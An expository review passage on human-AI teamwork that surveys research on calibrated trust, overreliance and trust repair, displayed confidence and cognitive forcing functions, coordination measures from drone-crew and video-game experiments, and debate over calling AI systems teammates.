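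Accepting the system's answers at random is worse than accepting all of them because the system is more accurate than the user overall. The user is right 70 per cent of the time, so she gains only by taking over cases where the system is right less often than that. When she mostly avoids the system's errors, she decides 25 cases herself. The system would have been right in only 10 of them, and she is right in 17.5 on average.

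The example assumes that she is as accurate on those 25 cases as on any others. If the system's errors fall on cases that are hard for everyone, her accuracy there might drop to 40 per cent. She would then get 10 of the 25 right and finish with 80, no better than if she had accepted everything, because doubting a system helps only when the person can improve on its answer.

You can't tell from someone's generally trusting attitude which of these users they will resemble. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 19 per cent.

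### How trust in an AI teammate starts and falls

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-teaming* that trust in AI teammates tends to start too high and decline, whereas trust in human-only teams builds over time. They attribute the decline to people overestimating the AI system at first. They also report that people generally trust new human members more than new AI members. Both findings can hold if people's initial trust in an AI system is higher than its abilities warrant but lower than their trust in a new human teammate. In a chess task, however, people trusted an AI system's suggestions more than a person's, probably because they knew that chess programs are far better than people. People's initial expectations may change in other tasks too as they gain experience with AI.

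Trust in automation also seems to develop in a different order from trust in a teammate. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a working relationship, because a newcomer can hear about it from others, and that benevolence matters more as people get to know each other. Lee and See report the opposite order for Muir and Moray's operators, who began with faith in the automation, then considered whether it was dependable, and only later whether it was predictable. The operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before using it. People who first learn about an AI system from its maker's description may likewise begin by trusting claims that its performance then fails to match.

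When people trust a system too much, losing some of that trust is an improvement, but they can lose too much. Abbass and colleagues describe experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people assumed that an unfamiliar automated aid was trustworthy. After working with it, they began to ignore it even when it performed better than they did. Continuous feedback that compared the aid's performance with their own eliminated this underuse. People may have ignored the aid because they notice a machine's errors more easily than their own. The user in the constructed example would see the system's 20 wrong answers, but without feedback she might never learn that she would have got 30 wrong herself.

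People can also lose trust in an AI system that communicates badly. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* reports an experiment that compared all-human teams with human-AI teams when messages were incomplete or ambiguous. Ambiguous messages significantly damaged trust and collaboration in the human-AI teams. Its explanation is that an AI system gives few of the social signals that help people work out what a colleague meant.

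### Can an AI system repair trust after an error?

Researchers usually study trust repair by making a machine fail at a planned moment and varying what it says. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*) had an artificial teammate give wrong advice halfway through a simulated house search, and tested the effects of an apology and of statements about its uncertainty. Results on trust repair are mixed, and most come from studies of robots.

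| What the robot does | What earlier studies found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the failure and apologises | Among the most effective repairs, especially when the explanation is specific | *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) |
| Blames an outside cause | More effective than attributing the failure to a lack of integrity | *When Robots Say No* (2025) |
| Denies responsibility | Sometimes worse than saying nothing | *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) |
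| Promises to do better, then fails again | Trust falls further than if the robot had said nothing | *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* |

*When Robots Say No* reports that attempts to repair trust did not restore it to its earlier level, and *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effectiveness as failures accumulate.

Trust between people follows some of the same patterns. According to research on trust in general, summarised in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a violation can push trust below its starting level, and trust is then harder to rebuild than it was to build. Trust is especially hard to repair after a violation of values. Lee and See cite Sitkin and Roth (1993), who found that formal rules and contracts do not restore trust after someone in an organisation violates shared values, and can weaken it further. This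 resembles the finding that a robot gains least by blaming its failure on a lack of integrity.

It is less clear whether trust in machines is harder to repair than trust in people. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories, says that it is, and that one major failure can end trust in a machine permanently. An experiment described by Gall and Stanton (2024) in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more* offers some support. People looked for patterns with help from a computer, an avatar or a human agent. They trusted the more humanlike partners less at first, but lost less trust when those partners made errors, and attempts to repair that trust worked better.

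That resistance to losing trust means that people keep relying on a humanlike partner despite evidence that it performs poorly. Repairing trust can have the same effect. A team can usually learn something from a colleague's apology, because she has a reason to be more careful next time. A route planner that apologises for sending an ambulance into a street market will make the same mistake next Saturday unless someone corrects its data. If the apology restores the dispatcher's trust, she is worse off. An explanation that identifies the missing data is more useful, because she can use it to decide which cases to take over.

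Repairing trust after an error may be difficult for language models. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but disagreed about what kind of apology suited a hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. A model's explanation of why it invented something may also be wrong.

### When one member's view of the AI spreads

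Team members judge an AI system partly by what their teammates say about it. Schmutz and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies measured one person's trust in one AI system and that researchers had only recently begun to study trust as a property of the whole team.

Older research on automation shows that a colleague's opinion can strongly affect behaviour. People respond more slowly to an alarm after it has given false warnings. In a 1995 experiment that Lee and See describe, Bliss and colleagues counteracted this without changing the alarm, using gossip suggesting that false alarms were rarer than they were. Reputation has a similar effect on trust in newer agents. Gall and Stanton describe a study in which people transcribed speech with a software partner and trusted it significantly more if they had heard good things about it.

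This spread of trust is more useful when members share what they have seen the AI do than when they share only their opinions of it. Suppose four dispatchers use the same planner, and each has checked ten of its routes. If the planner is right 80 per cent of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from ten routes has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Pooling all 40 routes would cut that to about 6 points. But if three of the dispatchers adopt the view of the first, the team has four matching opinions based on only ten routes. A researcher who averaged their trust ratings would see strong agreement and might mistake it for good evidence.

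Sharing details also helps colleagues work out when they can still use the planner. A colleague who hears "It sends us through the market on Saturdays" rather than "It's useless" can keep using it from Monday to Friday.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

An obvious way to help users know when an AI system is likely to be wrong is to have it explain its answers or show how sure it is. Bansal and colleagues tested both in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. They received advice from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

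For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI system alone 84 per cent. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, which is complementarity, meaning that the two together did better than either alone. Also highlighting the words that supported the answer, as an explanation, gave 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve results either.

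Explanations failed to help because they made people agree with the AI system more often, whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes on those reviews were so obvious to most readers that people learned to rely on it less.

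The 89 per cent is weaker evidence for displaying confidence than it appears. Everyone who received the AI system's answers also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show what people would have scored with the answers alone. Bansal and colleagues had also adjusted the confidence figures to match how often the system was right.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

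| Uncertainty shown | Correct decisions | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| For each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| For each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| For the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. People who saw a score for each step were less likely to open the sources or search the web, as if they took the scores as a substitute for checking.

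A system's displayed confidence helps only if it is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. In the constructed example, a display that marked 75 answers as safe would bring its user to 87.5 correct answers if 70 of them were right, but only to 77.5 if it marked them at random. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates because they wanted to reflect how language models, which are often overconfident, behave. Their result therefore applies to the estimates they displayed, not to every display. Users may also ignore the displayed confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI system. Its confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation substantially changed the effect of confidence.

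### Prompts that make people decide first

Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI system's answer. Cognitive forcing functions, the interfaces that do this, may ask users to decide before seeing the system's suggestion, or make them wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI adviser identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

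When the adviser was wrong, people who simply saw its suggestion with an explanation followed it in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent with a forcing function. But the overall results barely changed. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle column is approximate, and is calculated from the other two using the fact that the adviser was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

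| Help received | When the adviser was wrong | When the adviser was right (calculated) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Suggestion with a forcing function | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing functions stopped people from following some bad advice but apparently also led them to reject some good advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, 33 per cent of decisions were right with a forcing function and 35 per cent without. This happens when a remedy mainly makes people rely less on a system. Such a remedy could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does far more harm than ignoring good advice, as it may in medicine.

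The experiment also shows why trust is a poor goal in itself. People who said they trusted the adviser more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it was right.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three prompts used as forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

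*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for people reviewing longer work from a language model. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would change if one step were different, some did both, and some had no prompt.

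People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered a different step accepted the most. That was the only significant difference, so neither prompt clearly beat having none. The assumptions group also had the highest raw accuracy, but after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without a prompt. The study therefore only weakly supports their advice to ask users about assumptions.

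### Evidence that is cheap to check

*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, tracing a proposed route through a maze is easier than finding one. Highlighting a phrase in a beer review doesn't save the reader that effort, because they still have to read the review to know whether the phrase is typical of it.

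Sources can help users of language models in the same way, but only if people open them. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the cited material does little to support the answer. A designer could reduce that risk by showing the relevant sentence beside the claim so that the user can compare them. The ambulance planner might similarly show the time of the latest traffic report for each road. If the report for the road ahead is six hours old, the dispatcher can see that she should call the crew before relying on the route.

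## Do people and AI systems coordinate as human teammates do?

In most experiments so far, teams have coordinated worse with an AI member than with a skilled human one. Poor coordination matters even when trust is high, because a fully trusted colleague is little help if her information arrives after the decision. A software pilot in a drone crew sent its colleagues little information, and an AI video-game player that outscored nearly every human made its teams worse for several rounds. People sometimes adapted to such partners within minutes. Hardly any of this evidence comes from language-model agents.

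### From asking to anticipating

Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, proposed that teams coordinate explicitly while their workload is low and implicitly as it rises. The reason is that requests take up attention. If an officer on a warship needs an aircraft's altitude, she has to notice that she needs it, stop to ask the radar operator and wait for his answer, and he has to stop to give it. If he sends the altitude unasked, it takes one message and she doesn't have to wait.

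Researchers measure this with the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = information given ÷ information requested

Suppose two crews deal with the same ten minutes of radar contacts.

| | Items given | Items requested | Anticipation ratio | Messages for each item delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 60 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Crew B | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If every request gets one answer, 20 of crew A's 60 items were replies and members volunteered the other 40. All 30 of crew B's items were replies, so nobody in that crew anticipated what a teammate needed.

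The ratio counts messages without measuring their value. It goes up if a member reports every trivial change or if people give up asking. It also misses silent anticipation, such as a nurse handing over a clamp before being asked.

### Can crews learn to anticipate?

The US Navy's research programme on decisions under stress tested whether training could produce this shift. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes the part of the experiment run at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Six teams of five students ran the combat centre of a simulated ship in the Arabian Gulf. Each team completed a low-stress and a high-stress scenario before the training stage and two more scenarios after it. Four teams learned to recognise signs of stress, help overloaded colleagues and pass on information before anyone asked for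 it, while the other two served as a control group.

In some teams the officer in charge also gave regular summaries of the situation. The other members then needed to report only what differed from the summary, so one message could replace many questions.

Green concluded that the training improved performance but found no conclusive effect of stress. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who published the main results in 1999, found that trained teams did better than they had before and better than the control group. Several measures of communication were also consistent with a move towards implicit coordination. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, analysed data from the same experiment and found that high stress lowered teams' communication and coordination skills.

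The training combined several lessons, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from anticipation. A crew could also have done better because members helped whoever was overloaded.

### When anticipation stops working

*Team Implicit Coordination Processes* (Ramón Rico and colleagues, 2008) sets out a theory of how implicit coordination develops, and *Coordination Processes in Work Teams* (Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues, 2011) explains it in more detail. In this theory, implicit coordination consists of anticipation (what members expect of the task and of one another) and dynamic adjustment (how they keep changing their own actions to fit).

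They give the example of a firefighter who unrolls a hose up a staircase and sees that the metal couplings could catch on the handrails. He works out how much hose his colleagues nearest the fire will need and places the couplings where they cannot snag. Nobody asks him to, and his colleagues may never know there was a risk.

According to the theory, a team member relies on two kinds of knowledge. A mental model is stable and covers matters such as roles and usual methods. A situation model is the team's understanding of what is happening now, and it changes from minute to minute. A team can have a good mental model of fires in general and still misread a particular fire.

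Implicit coordination is therefore not always better. Rico and colleagues cite studies of emergency and other action teams in which implicit coordination usually worked, but when something unexpected happened, teams that started talking more did better than those that kept relying on anticipation. In another theoretical paper, *Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019), they explain that a team's mental model can stop fitting the task when the task changes. That would be consistent with the weak link between shared mental models and adaptation in the pooled studies.

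An AI team member would also need to make this switch. Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (*Human-AI teams*, 2023) argued that an AI system should anticipate what people need, but also detect when collaboration is breaking down and return to explicit coordination. One explicit method is closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it. Hagemann and colleagues noted that nobody had studied its effects in human-AI teams, where people might find constant confirmation disruptive.

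### Is a team's knowledge in its members' heads?

Rico's theory treats coordination as a result of the knowledge in members' heads. In 2013, Nancy Cooke and colleagues argued instead that a team's thinking is its interaction. Under this theory, called interactive team cognition, researchers should study the messages and their timing rather than add up what each member knows. Cooke repeated the case in *Team Cognition as Interaction* (2015), arguing that researchers need to measure team cognition at the team level.

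Much of the evidence comes from a drone simulator in Arizona, where a navigator, a pilot and a photographer work together to photograph targets. The navigator sends the pilot information about each target, the pilot and photographer negotiate altitude and airspeed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. Even if all three know their jobs, they will miss the target if the navigator's message arrives late.

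*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports an experiment with 20 all-human crews who flew five missions each. Observers' average rating of how well the crews worked together rose from 1.7 out of 5 on the first mission to about 3 on the last. After the first and last missions, crew members also rated how closely pairs of task concepts were related. Judged by these ratings, members' knowledge did not become significantly more similar or more accurate. With 20 crews, the test could have missed a modest change.

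The effects of changing a crew's members are harder to explain by shared knowledge. In *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke brought crew members back for a second session with either the same colleagues or different ones. The mixed crews, who had less shared history, adapted better to unexpected events. Perhaps working with new partners taught them more general habits, which would still be a kind of knowledge in each member's head.

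The pooled studies of human teams count against the strongest version of the theory, which holds that team cognition consists entirely of interaction. If that were true, measures of knowledge should not have improved predictions of performance, but they did. Cooke and other supporters of the theory could reply that most studies measure interaction too crudely to test the theory fairly.

The theory is useful for human-AI teams because it avoids asking what is in a software member's head. A researcher can analyse its messages in the same way as a person's. Cooke and colleagues calculate a coordination score for each target:

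κ = (time from information to feedback) ÷ (time from negotiation to feedback)

Suppose the navigator sends the target's details at 0 seconds, the pilot and photographer negotiate at 60, and the photographer confirms a good picture at 90. The score is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. If the navigator waits until 45 seconds, the score falls to 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5. A score below 1 means the negotiation began before the information arrived. The scores for a series of targets show whether a crew keeps the same rhythm, varies it or has none.

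The score applies equally well to software, so the concept transfers. But it does not identify the mechanism, because a program that sends messages on a timer could score the same as a pilot who knows what her colleagues need.

### A software pilot in the drone crew

Cooke and colleagues then put a working software pilot into the crew. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also describes the experiment. The pilot was the system from the 2010s that failed to anticipate its teammates' needs. It ran on about 2,400 rules and had a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

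Thirty crews took part. The pilot was the software in ten crews, an inexperienced participant in another ten, and in the last ten an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The navigator and photographer were always ordinary participants. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes and communicated only by text.

| Average result | Software pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Expert pilot |
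|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries about others, first mission to last | 5.5 to 5.8 | 14.2 to 7.4 | 17.9 to 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

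Crews with the expert scored significantly higher than crews with the software pilot or a novice, whose scores did not differ significantly. But crews with the software pilot took longer over each target than crews with a novice, and the software pilot crews' scores fell over the five missions, while crews with the expert improved.

The software seems to have had difficulty working with people. In 120 earlier test runs with simple simulated partners, it had scored 889 as a pilot, above the human average in this experiment, but it scored only 608 with human colleagues. Technical faults may explain some of the drop, because the software stopped interacting in four missions and the researchers had to estimate those scores.

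Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the software pilot "pulled" information by requesting it more than they "pushed" it by volunteering it. They cite as evidence that these crews gave few status updates, repeated more requests and did not ask fewer questions as they gained experience. In human crews, questions fell over time, as expected if members learn to anticipate one another.

Crews with the software pilot communicated less overall, sending fewer updates than the other crews and asking far fewer questions. Dividing status updates by the average of first-mission and last-mission inquiries gives a rough anticipation ratio of 2.6 for crews with the software, 1.8 for those with a novice and 1.7 for those with the expert. By this measure, the crews that coordinated worst would look like the best anticipators, because they asked so few questions. The researchers had given participants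 a template for writing to the software because it struggled with ordinary language, and this may have discouraged questions.

Crews with the expert pilot gave the most updates and asked the most questions. The expert's script included questions that prompted colleagues to pass on information in time. Asking questions therefore does not necessarily indicate poor coordination, and an AI member that asked them at the right time might help a crew as much as one that guessed correctly.

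People's beliefs about AI do not seem to explain the results. In the earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, the researchers told half the crews that their pilot was a computer program. Those crews scored 256 on average, and the others scored 259. The navigators and photographers who thought they had a software pilot also liked the pilot more. However, when asked later whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent of them said yes, though the question may have suggested the idea.

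### Too rigid or too loose

In *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019), Mustafa Demir and colleagues examined how stable coordination was in the three kinds of crew. Coordination was rigid in crews with the software pilot and unstable in crews with a novice. Crews with the expert were in between, in a state the researchers call metastable. They had a pattern of working that members could rely on but could leave when circumstances changed. These crews performed best and dealt best with unexpected events.

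A rigid crew might always settle the altitude 30 seconds after the navigator's message. That works until a new target appears close by and the crew has only 20 seconds. In an unstable crew, the photographer can't predict when the pilot will be ready to negotiate, so she has to keep checking.

The finding is plausible, but the evidence that the middle state causes good performance is weak. The expert's script was designed to move information efficiently, which could have raised scores regardless of its effect on stability. The rigid and unstable crews also had similar team scores. A stronger test would compare versions of the same software that differ in flexibility. Researchers can also make human crews more flexible by disrupting their routines during training.

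### A stronger player and a weaker team

When the software pilot worked with people, it did its job worse than people do. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Bruce Kogut and Patryk Perkowski tested an automated player that was better than nearly everyone.

In one experiment, 110 pairs of people played 12 one-minute rounds of a Nintendo game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. Two pairs shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some pairs with the game's built-in computer player. Kogut, one of the researchers, told Harvard Business Review in 2024 that the computer player collected 7.5 ingredients per round when playing alone, while people playing alone collected 6.4, and only 3 per cent of people beat it.

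In the first round after the change, pairs with the computer player collected 8 per cent fewer ingredients than pairs that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the sixth. Over all six rounds, each pair with the computer player collected about three fewer ingredients in total.

If solo scores added up, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients per round, and a person with the computer player would collect 13.9. An 8 per cent loss from 12.8 leaves about 11.8. By this rough calculation, pairs with the computer player initially collected about two ingredients per round fewer than their members' combined solo scores.

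Columbia Business School, where Kogut works, reports that people playing with a computer teammate became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into other players more often. They also trusted the computer player less and put in less effort. In surveys, 84 per cent preferred their human teammates, although everyone in a pair would have earned a bonus for a better score.

Players with low or medium skill lost the most. The most skilled players' teams collected slightly more with the computer player than before. These players may have had enough spare attention to watch an unfamiliar partner, or routines that still worked with one. Kogut suggests that companies introduce AI to their most skilled workers first. A one-minute game is limited evidence for that advice, but the advice fits the idea that coordinating with an AI system takes effort that struggling workers can't spare.

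Losing any familiar partner can disrupt a team, so the 8 per cent figure may reflect that loss as well as the effect of the computer player. The researchers also brought in new human players for comparison. According to Kogut, the disruption spread to the neighbouring pair, whose members had not changed, only when the new player was a computer.

The computer player did not discuss tactics or take instructions, so the recovery probably came from people learning how it moved, which took them about six minutes. A system whose behaviour changes with every update or prompt would be harder to learn.

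### An expert posing as an AI

The gap between human teams and supposed human-AI teams did not close in an experiment by Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*. Teams of three flew a virtual-reality spacecraft through a series of rings. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the surroundings. Ten teams were all human. In the other 12, the researchers introduced the third member as an AI agent called Alice, who was really an experimenter with expert knowledge of the task.

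Teams with Alice passed through fewer rings. The difference was significant for the smaller rings, which were harder to fly through, but not for the large ones. It was not significant in the first session but became significant in the second and third, even though people came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy.

Alice moved the controls about as often as a human in the same role, but her teammates moved theirs more often than people in all-human teams did. They also talked less, and their pupils were wider, a sign of arousal. Qin and colleagues suggest that people were overcorrecting for faults they perceived in Alice's flying, and that reduced communication may have contributed. Less talking cannot be the whole explanation, because teams with Alice also did worse in trials where nobody could speak.

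The label "AI" did not necessarily cause the harm, because the teams also differed in other ways. The third member of the all-human teams was new to the task, while the experimenter had trained to behave consistently and may have been less responsive. The two kinds of team also took part in separate phases of the study. In the drone experiment, where the pilot was an inexperienced participant in every crew, the label made no difference to the score.

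### What joint work requires

In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues described what people and machines need to work together. They started from a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue a common goal and put effort into staying coordinated. For example, a member who cannot continue is expected to warn the others. Members also have to be predictable to one another, open to direction when circumstances change, and willing to maintain common ground.

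From this, Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for designers. An automated team member should make its status and intentions clear and notice those of others. It should be able to negotiate goals, help direct attention to what matters, and keep the effort of coordinating low. They drew these requirements from research on how people work together and did not test the list in an experiment.

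Designers can program software to do what an agreement requires, even though it cannot feel bound by one. In the four missions, the software pilot broke the compact when it stopped interacting, although its teammates were sending it well-structured messages on time. A simple automatic warning that the pilot had failed would have saved them from waiting for an answer.

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned some of these ideas into a design method called interdependence analysis. A designer divides the job into subtasks and lists the abilities each one needs. For each ability, the designer asks whether each member could do the work alone, could do it but unreliably, would need help, or could not do it at all. The designer then asks whether another member's help would be essential or would only make the work more reliable or efficient. Wherever members depend on each other, the designer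 specifies what must be observable, predictable and directable.

One subtask is rerouting an ambulance that is already on its way. The planner can compare hundreds of routes in a second, but only the dispatcher knows about the Saturday street market. The planner should therefore do the rerouting with the dispatcher's help, which is essential on Saturdays and may improve reliability on other days.

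| Requirement | What the dispatcher needs from the planner | What the planner needs from the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | A display of which roads it assumes are open and when it last received traffic data | Road closures entered in a form it can read |
| Predictable | No change of route unless it saves at least two minutes | Closures entered before the market opens |
| Directable | A way to block a street and get a new route at once | An answer when it asks her to confirm a closure |

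A screen that shows only the recommended route would fail on the first row, because the dispatcher could not see that the planner is treating the market street as open. A button for rejecting the route would let her veto it but not direct the planner, which might then suggest another route through the same street. The analysis also gives her work to do, and if nobody has time to enter closures on Friday evening, the design will fail however good the planner is.

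Johnson's group used this approach to prepare for the virtual round of a US robotics contest in 2013, which it won. The win shows that a team can use the method on a demanding job, but there was no comparison group. The method is easiest to apply when designers can list the subtasks in advance, which is possible for an ambulance planner but much harder for a language-model agent that might be asked to do almost anything.

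### Language-model agents that speak without being asked

Language-model agents can take part in ordinary conversation, so they don't need the message template that the drone crews used, but they still have to decide when to speak. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) examines this choice in groups of people making forecasts together. A reactive agent provides information only when a member asks. A proactive one follows the discussion, identifies something the group needs to know and looks it up unprompted. The researchers note that few studies have tested conversational agents in teams with several people.

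In the 2025 experiment on inferring a teammate's goals, the timing of the agent's messages did not significantly affect performance. But that experiment paired one person with one agent, so it does not show what would happen if a current agent served as the pilot in a drone crew, where its colleagues cannot see the information it has.

Researchers who run that test will need a better measure than the anticipation ratio. The effort of writing discourages a person from volunteering too much information. A language model has no such limit, but its colleagues still have to read what it sends. Suppose an agent volunteers 100 items during a 40-minute mission and its colleagues make only 10 requests, all of which it answers. The ratio is 11, far above crew A's 3. If only 10 of the volunteered items are useful and each item takes five seconds to read, a colleague who reads all 100 spends seven and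 a half minutes on useless ones.

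## Does it help to treat an AI system as a teammate?

Designers of a conversational agent can give it a name, a friendly manner and a place on the team, or they can present it as software. Treating it as a teammate seems to help when that means giving it a real share of the work and telling it clearly what to do. There is no good evidence that being friendly to it improves the work. An AI member can also change how the people on a team talk to one another, but the experiments on this lasted only minutes.

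### The objection to the word "teammate"

The main objection has four steps:

1. Human teams work well partly because members share the consequences of success and failure, answer to one another and feel obliged to help.
2. An AI system has no stake in the result, does not answer for its mistakes and owes nobody anything.
3. Findings about human teams that depend on those ties therefore do not carry over to human-AI teams.
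4. The word "teammate" misleads people because it suggests that the ties exist.

Social ties seem to help human teams. Lyons and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which members' liking for one another, their commitment to the task and their pride in the group each predicted performance. Part of this correlation arises because good performance strengthens these ties. Another tie is psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody on the team will embarrass or punish a member for speaking up. For example, a nurse who feels safe will admit that she has lost count of the swabs.

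Software almost certainly lacks these ties. If an ambulance arrives late, the dispatcher may have to explain herself at an inquiry and may feel that she let the crew down, but nothing happens to the route-planning software. Critics of robot teammates argued in 2007 that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, so people might distrust them and reject them from their teams.

A team is not always worse off without such a tie. When people produce something together, it is hard to see who did what, so one of them can leave the effort to the rest. Obligation discourages this through loyalty and the fear of blame. An AI route planner works the same whether or not anyone is watching, so it doesn't need loyalty for that. But loyalty also leads a colleague to mention a danger outside her own job, and a planner will do so only if its designers provided for it. Other findings about human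 teams, such as the value of sending information before anyone asks for it, don't depend on obligation.

Psychological safety may even be easier to achieve with a machine. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people could find it easier to guess, brainstorm or report bad news with a system that does not judge them. This benefit would not require the system to have any obligation to the person, though it might vanish if the person's manager can read the conversation.

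Whether the word "teammate" misleads people is a separate, factual question. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and advocate of human-centred AI, prefers to think of AI systems as powerful tools. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) write in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* that human-centred design assumes people keep their agency if they control the goals and decisions and can override the system. The word "teammate" could weaken that control. A dispatcher who thinks of an AI planner as a colleague may feel that she ought to negotiate with it when she should overrule it.

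### Is depending on each other enough?

Lyons and colleagues defend the idea of a machine teammate without claiming that machines have feelings. They argue that the machine needs the authority to act and must communicate, make its intentions clear and share a mental model with the person. The two must also depend on each other. A machine could meet all these requirements without caring what happens to the team.

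However, their main example makes the objection harder to dismiss. A pilot treats an autopilot as part of the aircraft and sets a heading much as he would pick a floor in a lift. But he would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his trusted wingman. He can check what the autopilot does, but he has to believe that the wingman will protect him. The more people depend on a machine they cannot check, the more they want something like loyalty from it.

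Being humanlike is different from being a teammate. Lyons and colleagues mention Paro, a robot baby seal that people respond to warmly although it does no joint work. Factory robots that exchange parts with a worker depend closely on that worker and need no personality. People can also feel that a robot is on their side. In one study that Lyons and colleagues cite, people preferred robots in their own group to humans in another.

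The teammate-likeness model lists six qualities that make people see a machine as a teammate: agency, benevolence, interdependence, rich communication, synchrony with the person and focus on the team. When researchers asked workers about the intelligent technology they used, about a third called it a teammate. In a later study, people read descriptions of technologies that varied in these qualities. Interdependence, rich communication and team focus were each associated with greater commitment to the technology.

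These results describe perceptions, which may be wrong. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, warn that people look for human likeness in machines where there may be none. They add that a machine may not need every human social skill to be a good teammate, and they focus on communication, coordination and adaptation. Their example is OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks that beat champion players of the video game *Dota 2*. The networks did worse with human partners because they had learned the game by playing with one another, a problem that a friendlier manner would not have fixed.

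*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) offers the clearest evidence that interdependence creates a sense of being a team. The researchers asked 56 students to rank 12 objects by their value for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the objects again. The researchers told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. They also assigned some students to a "blue team" with a "blue computer", and called the rest "blue individuals" working with a "green computer".

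Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team. They rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, although it was identical for everyone, and they moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The team label made no significant difference on any measure. People can therefore feel that they share an outcome with a machine that has no stake in it.

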